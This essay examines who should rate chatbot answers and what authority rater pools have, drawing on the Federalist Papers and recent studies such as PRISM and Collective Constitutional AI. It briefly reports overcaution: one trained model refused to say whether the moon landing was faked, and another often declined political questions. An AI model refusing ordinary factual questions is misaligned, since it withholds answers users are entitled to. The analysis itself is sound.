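Their argument concerns knowledge as well as fairness. A wealthy lawyer may mean well and still not know which tax a small farmer can't pay. Similarly, a rater who has never used a screen reader may approve an answer that is useless to a blind person.

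Madison, who probably wrote Federalist Nos. 55 to 57, replied that representatives don't need to resemble the people to serve them well. In No. 56 he argued that members of the House would need local knowledge only on the few subjects Congress controlled, mainly commerce, taxation and the militia. A few well-informed people from each state could supply that knowledge. His argument doesn't transfer well to chatbots, because people ask them about almost any subject.

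In Federalist No. 57, Madison argued that a constitution should first secure wise and virtuous rulers and then keep them virtuous. He listed several safeguards, including representatives' gratitude to voters and the fact that lawmakers and their friends must live under the laws they make. But he thought these would be "very insufficient" without frequent elections. Raters who use the chatbot may live under their own decisions, but a physician in California who rates answers for patients in Kenya does not. Nobody elects raters, so they lack the restraint Madison considered essential.

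Two centuries later, the political theorist Bernard Manin defended part of the Anti-Federalists' argument. In *The Principles of Representative Government* (1997), he observed that voters need a reason to prefer one candidate, so they look for a quality the others lack. A citizen who is typical in every way has no such quality. Elections therefore tend to select people who stand out, even when everyone can vote and run for office. Manin still considered elections partly democratic, because all citizens have an equal vote and can use it to dismiss their rulers.

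Developers who pick raters for their talent create the same kind of elite, but without giving people an equal vote in choosing it. Anthropic chose its regular workers for their lively conversation, and they were younger and better educated than its other workers.

Smith also warned the convention on 25 June 1788 that senators would in practice hold their seats for life and so stop depending on the people. He wanted to make them ineligible for a time after six years in office. A developer could easily rotate its raters, but it would lose experienced people and the long records that help it catch careless or colluding raters.

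### How the pools score

| Pool | Resembles those affected | Who authorizes it | Whom it answers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained team | Poorly | The developer | The developer |
| Domain experts | Very poorly, by design | The developer, often after a profession has certified them | The developer and sometimes a professional body |
| Users who give feedback | Poorly, though all are affected themselves | Nobody | Nobody |
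| Representative sample | Fairly well, on the traits used to match it | The developer | Usually nobody |

The people a model affects can't dismiss anyone in these four pools. Users who react have the best claim to speak for themselves, since nobody has to be elected to say that an answer didn't help them. But they need a stronger justification when their reactions change the answers other people get.

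Professional certification is a limited kind of authorization. A licensing board allows a psychiatrist to treat patients, who have usually agreed to treatment, but it doesn't appoint the psychiatrist to decide how a chatbot talks to strangers in other countries.

Organisations can be held accountable without elections. The political scientists Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane list other mechanisms, including courts, reputational damage and customers taking their money elsewhere, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. These mechanisms put more pressure on developers than on raters, which supports Coyne's case for keeping responsibility with the developer. They work less well for someone whose employer chose the chatbot, or for the target of a harassing message that a chatbot helped write.

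The political theorist Jane Mansbridge points out that accountability can also mean that representatives explain what they did and why. Experts do comparatively well by this standard when they write rubrics, because a critic can read the criteria and object to one of them.

### Choosing raters by lot

A representative sample does better on resemblance than the other pools, and some philosophers think that choosing people by lot can also give them authority. Alexander Guerrero, for example, argued in *Against Elections* (2014) that voters know too little about what officials do to hold them to account, while powerful interests can afford to watch officials closely and influence them. He proposed replacing a general legislature with many smaller ones, each devoted to a single subject. Each would have about 300 randomly chosen citizens, serving three-year terms, who would hear from experts,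 consult the public and then make law.

Guerrero's proposal avoids the problem Smith and Manin raise, since a lottery doesn't favour people who stand out. It also gives every citizen the same chance of holding power, which partly makes up for the lack of a vote. But the citizens he would select have years to learn about one subject, and their decisions are law, while a person who spends an hour comparing chatbot answers has neither that time nor that power.

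For representative samples in AI research, researchers usually recruit people who have already signed up for paid surveys or online work, then match the group to the population by age, gender and a few other traits. This isn't a fair lottery, because people who never sign up have no chance of selection. Such a group can still give good evidence of what the public thinks, but it lacks the authority of one chosen by fair lottery.

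In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) tested how much resemblance matters. They recruited 1,500 English-speaking people born in 75 countries, including samples from the United States and the United Kingdom matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. The participants had 8,011 conversations with 21 language models, often about subjects such as abortion, religion and immigration, and rated the answers from "terrible" to "perfect" without guidelines on what made an answer good.

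The researchers then simulated a small group choosing one model for everybody. They drew random groups of 10 to 100 people from each national sample, and groups of 100 made up of only men, only white people, or only people aged 45 and over. Each group chose the model it had rated highest, and the researchers checked how the rest of the population had rated that model.

Smaller groups were more likely to choose a model that the population liked less. Groups drawn from one part of the population tended to leave everyone else worse off. But in the American sample, a group of 100 white people seemed to choose better for the population as a whole than a representative group of 100 did, although non-white participants were worse off. A developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white panel. Madison feared majorities that would deliberately sacrifice a minority, but here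 the minority lost out through people's ordinary preferences.

No panel could have satisfied everyone. When the American participants saw the most popular model's answer beside those of three random rivals, they chose it at most 45% of the time, compared with the 25% expected by chance. The experiment compared only finished models from 2023, so it doesn't show how much the choice of raters would matter in training.

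A representative sample also contains few people from small minorities. With 1,000 people, an estimate of the public's views has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. A group that makes up 1% of the public would supply about ten of those people, so the margin for that group's views would be about 31 points.

Coyne therefore distinguishes a representative pool from a diverse one. A developer that wants to learn how an answer might cause harm needs people from the groups likely to suffer that harm, and may need many more of them than their share of the population. Proportions matter more when the developer asks a group to make a decision for the public, because the group's claim to decide depends on how closely it resembles the public. The same sample may therefore not suit both purposes.

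### A constitution written by the public

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues describe how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked 1,002 American adults to supply the principles for an AI grader. The researchers matched the sample to the population by age, gender, income and geography, but not by race, because their survey company's tools didn't allow it.

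They also excluded people who had never read or talked about generative AI, since an earlier trial that included them had produced poor data. They didn't expect this to bias the results much, because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But a chatbot can affect people who have never heard of it, for example when a landlord or employer uses it.

Participants used Polis, a website on which people propose statements and vote on other people's. Each had to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates and statements that were nonsensical, offensive, or impossible to carry out by changing a model's principles, which left 275 statements.

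The researchers didn't simply keep the most popular statements. Polis sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns, one with about 65% of the people and the other with 35%. Each statement $s$ then received a score for its support across the groups $g$:

$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s).$$

Group-aware consensus (GAC) is the product of the two groups' agreement rates. If 95% of the larger group and 60% of the smaller one agree with a statement, it scores 0.95 × 0.60 = 0.57. That is below the researchers' cutoff of 0.723, so the statement would fail even though about 83% of all participants agree with it. A statement with equal support in both groups would need about 85% in each to pass.

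The smaller group could block a statement that the larger one supported. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) understates this protection when it describes the process as a kind of majority rule, in which principles chosen by most participants would govern. But the protection applies only to groups that Polis identified. Suppose a minority makes up 5% of the participants and all its members are in the larger group. If they all oppose a statement that everyone else supports, the statement still scores about 0.92 and passes easily.

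The public's principles and Anthropic's shared roughly half their ideas. The public placed more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, including for disabled people. More than half of the public's principles described something the AI should do, while Anthropic's focused more on what it should avoid.

The researchers trained two models that differed only in their principles. The models scored about the same on tests of general knowledge and mathematics, and human raters found them about equally helpful. The raters slightly favoured Anthropic's version on harmlessness, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. The public's version showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, with the gap especially large on disability. Smith would have expected people to bring knowledge of their own needs. The lower bias fits that view, though the researchers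 didn't trace it to particular participants.

The model trained on the public's principles was also less evasive about a factual dispute in at least one example. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the model trained on Anthropic's principles declined to answer.

But in a test based on opinion surveys, the public's version gave answers that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give political opinions. The participants had asked for an impartial chatbot, which wouldn't answer surveys as a citizen would, so following people's wishes can make a model less representative of them.

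The researchers kept much of the control. They wrote 21 starting statements, decided which submissions to remove, merged similar ones, and reworded the results as instructions. They chose the cutoff so that the public's list would match the 95 ideas in Anthropic's. Participants didn't decide which principle should take priority when two conflicted, and they didn't vote on the finished text. Huang and colleagues acknowledge these limits and say that participants' input shouldn't be taken as the will of the American public.

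### OpenAI's consultation on its Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI consulted about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All could read English. Without reading the Model Spec, each person ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen, and explained the rankings.

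OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The participants agreed with the model about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% may overstate public support for the document. OpenAI had trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, so the model may have agreed with people partly because of that training. People can also like most of the answers a model gives using a document while objecting to a rule in it.

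A researcher and an AI system separately turned the disagreements into proposed changes. OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. They were less willing to change the document's most fundamental rules. They also considered risks that a participant looking at one answer might miss, such as mass manipulation under a permissive rule.

In Mansbridge's terms, OpenAI gave an account of its decisions by publishing its method and discussing the changes it made and those it declined. But it didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant, so communication was one-way. OpenAI lists this as a limitation of the study, along with the concern that such an automated process might not provide enough legitimacy.

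OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* nevertheless says the company is investing in methods such as collective alignment to help keep humanity in control of how AI behaves. Control would require the company to accept some results it disagrees with, and the 2025 consultation gave participants no power to make it do so.

### Who writes the options

Even a perfectly representative sample of people can choose only from the answers they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this matters. Meta, where most of the researchers worked, had the polling company YouGov survey 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among four answers to everyday prompts. Three of the four were AI-generated and curated by hand to cover different values, such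 as religious tradition or secular reasoning, and self-expression or security.

People in every country varied widely in their answers, but the 21 language models that answered the same prompts did not. The models' English answers consistently leaned towards secular reasoning and self-expression. By the researchers' measure, the models' values matched those of only 41% of people.

When a model wrote four answers to a prompt in the usual way, the set included one with traditional values only 15% of the time on average. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a user says, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people would want an answer that affirms their faith, but they can't express that preference through their ratings if all four answers are secular.

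When the researchers asked one model to write four answers that "represent diverse values", the share of sets with a traditional answer rose to 60%. They then trained models to favour each set of values. Models trained on the varied answers won about 70–90% of comparisons with the originals on expressing the chosen values, while models trained on the usual answers were hardly better than the originals. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results, so the experiment shows that varied answers make values easier to learn, but not that real users would prefer the trained models.

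Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 paid annotators in the same five countries. A subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so a developer can see where people disagree before combining their views. Meta published the data without committing to follow the annotators' choices in its own products, and any developer who trains on the dataset decides how to use those choices.

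Community Alignment's annotators had also shown little preference for answers that validated the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues checked whether language explained this by looking only at the English data, where annotators chose the more agreeable answer in 16.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 15.7%, so language doesn't seem to be the reason. The variety of answers may explain it, since people comparing answers with very different values have more to judge than how flattering each one is.

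### Newer projects in 2026

*PLURAL* (2026) introduces another dataset for teaching models the values of particular countries, with about 18,000 examples each for India and Brazil. It criticises PRISM for leaning towards Western countries and for having too few people from each country to train national versions. A developer with a version for each country would no longer need one answer that suits everybody. But Kirk and colleagues found wide disagreement within countries, so national versions would still leave many people with a model they wouldn't have chosen.

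*DeliberationBench* (2026) takes its standard from four large American polls, held between 2019 and 2023, that recorded participants' opinions on 65 proposals before and after small-group discussions. It then tests in an experiment whether talking to a language model changes people's opinions in a similar way. This gives a representative body a role in judging models, though the participants were discussing public policy and never agreed to set a standard for chatbots.

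*Habermolt* (2026) describes a more radical idea, a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of people. Each agent starts from its user's own views and takes part when the user can't. This would give people a representative they chose themselves, which no pool of raters does. But the agent's behaviour also depends on the language model behind it. If unelected raters shaped that model, they would influence every user's representative.

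### What it costs in money and time

PRISM shows that asking a broad group of people can be cheap. Kirk and colleagues paid £9 an hour for work that took 70 minutes on average, or about £10.50 per participant. For 1,500 people that comes to roughly £15,750, or about 58p for each exchange they rated, excluding the recruitment company's fees and the researchers' time.

Meta paid Community Alignment's annotators between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. Developers pay no wages to users who tap a heart, but they do have to pay for filtering and testing that feedback.

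Deliberation takes longer. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) describes a virtual citizens' assembly held in April and May 2023 for a study of the Habermas Machine, an AI system that drafts statements a group might agree on. The participants, who were demographically representative of the United Kingdom, met online in groups of four or five for an hour a week over three weeks. They spent about 15 minutes on each of nine questions. Even with that much time, the assembly did not include the expert testimony and fact-finding that a real citizens' assembly would.

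If a developer paid 300 people PRISM's rate to spend 15 minutes each on a question, nine questions would take 675 hours and cost about £6,100 in wages. The 33,000 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model would take almost 2.5 million hours and cost about £22 million. A representative body could therefore discuss general principles or a few hard cases at little expense, but the developer would still need hired raters or AI graders to apply its decisions.

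The larger drawback may be the loss of control. A developer that agrees in advance to follow a panel's decision might have to release a model it considers worse, or one that earns less money. Consultations avoid this by leaving the final decision with the developer.

### Borrowed authority

Coyne sees a risk of what the philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham call agency laundering if a company keeps the final decision but speaks as though the public had made it. The company would be making its own choices look like someone else's so that it seemed less responsible for the results. A developer might screen raters for agreement with its staff, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, and later describe their judgments as the voice of the community. If the model then caused harm, the community would appear to share the blame, even though the developer had removed the people most likely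 to disagree.

Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues similarly argue in *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?* that technology companies use the language of democracy without working out how to provide collective governance. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls most such efforts superficial and warns that companies can use them to appear egalitarian without changing anything important.

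Neither the Anthropic experiment nor the OpenAI consultation fits this description exactly, because both reports state who made the decisions. OpenAI would come closer to laundering if it later defended an unpopular rule by saying that 80% of the public agreed with it. The difference between consultation and authority shows in what happens when the panel and the company disagree. A developer could settle this beforehand by listing the questions on which it will follow the panel and those it can veto. It could then publish its reasons for each veto.

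### Giving each question to a different pool

Coyne recommends splitting the judgment of an answer into separate questions and choosing a pool of raters for each according to what could make an answer right.

He sends factual questions to people with relevant knowledge, questions about offensiveness to a sample of the community, and politically controversial questions to a representative body with some authority to decide. He leaves style largely to the developer, which has a reputation to protect and some right to decide how its product sounds. Evidence of what customers like can help with that decision.

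The method of combining ratings should also change. If most competent physicians in a group say a dose is dangerous, it may make sense to record only the majority's verdict. But if 30% of a community finds a word offensive, a majority vote would record the word as inoffensive and hide what the developer wanted to know, so the developer should keep the percentage. The developer also shouldn't use agreement between raters as a test of quality here, because raters who accurately represent a divided community will disagree.

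One of Coyne's examples shows how hard it is to separate these questions. He asks whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 American presidential election or refuse to answer. He accepts that who won is a matter of fact, but he would let a representative body decide how the chatbot responds, because a refusal raises concerns about democratic legitimacy. A body with that power could vote to have the chatbot withhold a well-established fact. It would be safer to let the body decide which subjects the chatbot raises or adds commentary on, but not whether it answers factual questions truthfully.

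A harder test is a medical question that is also politically disputed, such as when a woman who is eight weeks pregnant asks a chatbot whether abortion pills are safe. Physicians can judge whether the answer describes the risks correctly and says when to seek help. Raters sampled from different communities can show who would be offended by "fetus" or "unborn child". A representative body could decide whether the chatbot should bring up moral objections that the woman didn't ask about, and the developer could choose how warm or brief the answer should be.

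This division is useful, but opponents of abortion may reject its first step, arguing that treating the question as medical already takes a side because "safe" leaves out the life they most want to protect. Someone has to decide where the medical part ends. Coyne recognises a similar problem when values conflict, and suggests using the same framework to choose who resolves the conflict. For abortion, that would probably be the representative body. If that body accepts that the chatbot should answer the medical question, the physicians can judge the facts without settling the moral dispute.

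The developer must also decide which public the body represents. In PRISM, participants from the United States started conversations about abortion more often than those from any other region. An American panel might want detailed rules on the subject, while people elsewhere might find those rules strange or contrary to their own law. Separate panels for each country would help with legal differences, but someone who holds the majority view of another country would still be outvoted in their own.

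Even with the right people in each role, training can mix their judgments. If physicians choose the more accurate of two answers and it happens to say "fetus", the reward model may learn to reward the word as well as the accuracy. Developers can reduce this by asking about one quality at a time and varying the others. They must then decide how much weight to give each quality. When Meta changed the weight on hearts from 0.1 to 0.3, the model became noticeably less helpful, so whoever sets such weights has considerable power over the result. Coyne's recommendation makes that power easier to see, but it doesn't include a method for setting the weights.

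### The case against democratizing AI

In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Johannes Himmelreich (2022) argues that wider and deeper public participation is the wrong aim. He objects that participation doesn't answer any real demand for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, and uses so many resources that it creates injustices. He also argues that it leads to moral oversights of its own and is the wrong response to the injustices that motivate calls for it. He would instead make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

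The objection about legitimacy is convincing for much of what chatbots do. A company doesn't need public permission to make its product cheerful, and a user who dislikes the result can leave. The objection is less convincing for political or medical answers that reach hundreds of millions of people, especially when the main alternatives come from companies that train on similar feedback. Zhang and colleagues found that someone who switches models may keep getting answers that reflect the same values.

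Himmelreich can support his point about duplication by noting that legislatures already have the authorization and accountability that every pool of raters lacks. A law on how chatbots must respond to suicidal users would have a stronger claim to obedience than a vote by 1,000 paid participants. But a legislature can't review thousands of individual answers, and some subjects are risky to leave to it. Officials who set rules for what chatbots say about the government would be judging their own case, as Madison said of creditors who vote on laws about debt.

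The cost objection depends on what the public is asked to do. PRISM's budget was tiny by a large developer's standards. An unpaid process would favour people with time to spare, and paying participants reduces that unfairness. But payment doesn't give them a share of the profits. People who provide feedback usually receive none, which is partly why Kirk and colleagues describe participation as "thin".

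OpenAI's consultation supports Himmelreich's worry about moral oversights. Participants judged each answer in isolation, and OpenAI notes that someone could, for example, approve of erotic content without considering child safety or the risk of emotional dependence. More time, expert testimony and discussion might help, which is one reason to prefer Guerrero's kind of panel to a survey. The public's emphasis on accessibility suggests that experts and company staff overlook things too.

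His last objection is hard to answer with better sampling. Someone who loses a job because of a biased AI system needs a way to appeal and perhaps compensation, and a seat on a panel that rates chatbot answers provides neither.

Other philosophers defend democratization more broadly. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, conclude that eight common sceptical arguments seem plausible at first but rest on misconceptions. Sean Donahue, in *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*, argues that rule by those who know best would deny a people the chance to achieve something morally valuable together, even if the usual objections to such rule didn't apply to AI. This is a reason for public participation that doesn't depend on the public making better decisions than experts. But it offers little support for a survey whose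 results a company can ignore, since its participants haven't decided anything.

Himmelreich's alternative and a representative panel could also work together. An elected legislature could require large developers to hold panels on specified questions, have an independent body draw the participants by lot, and make developers publish their reasons for overruling a panel. The participants would still be unelected, but voters could remove the legislators who wrote the rules giving them their role.
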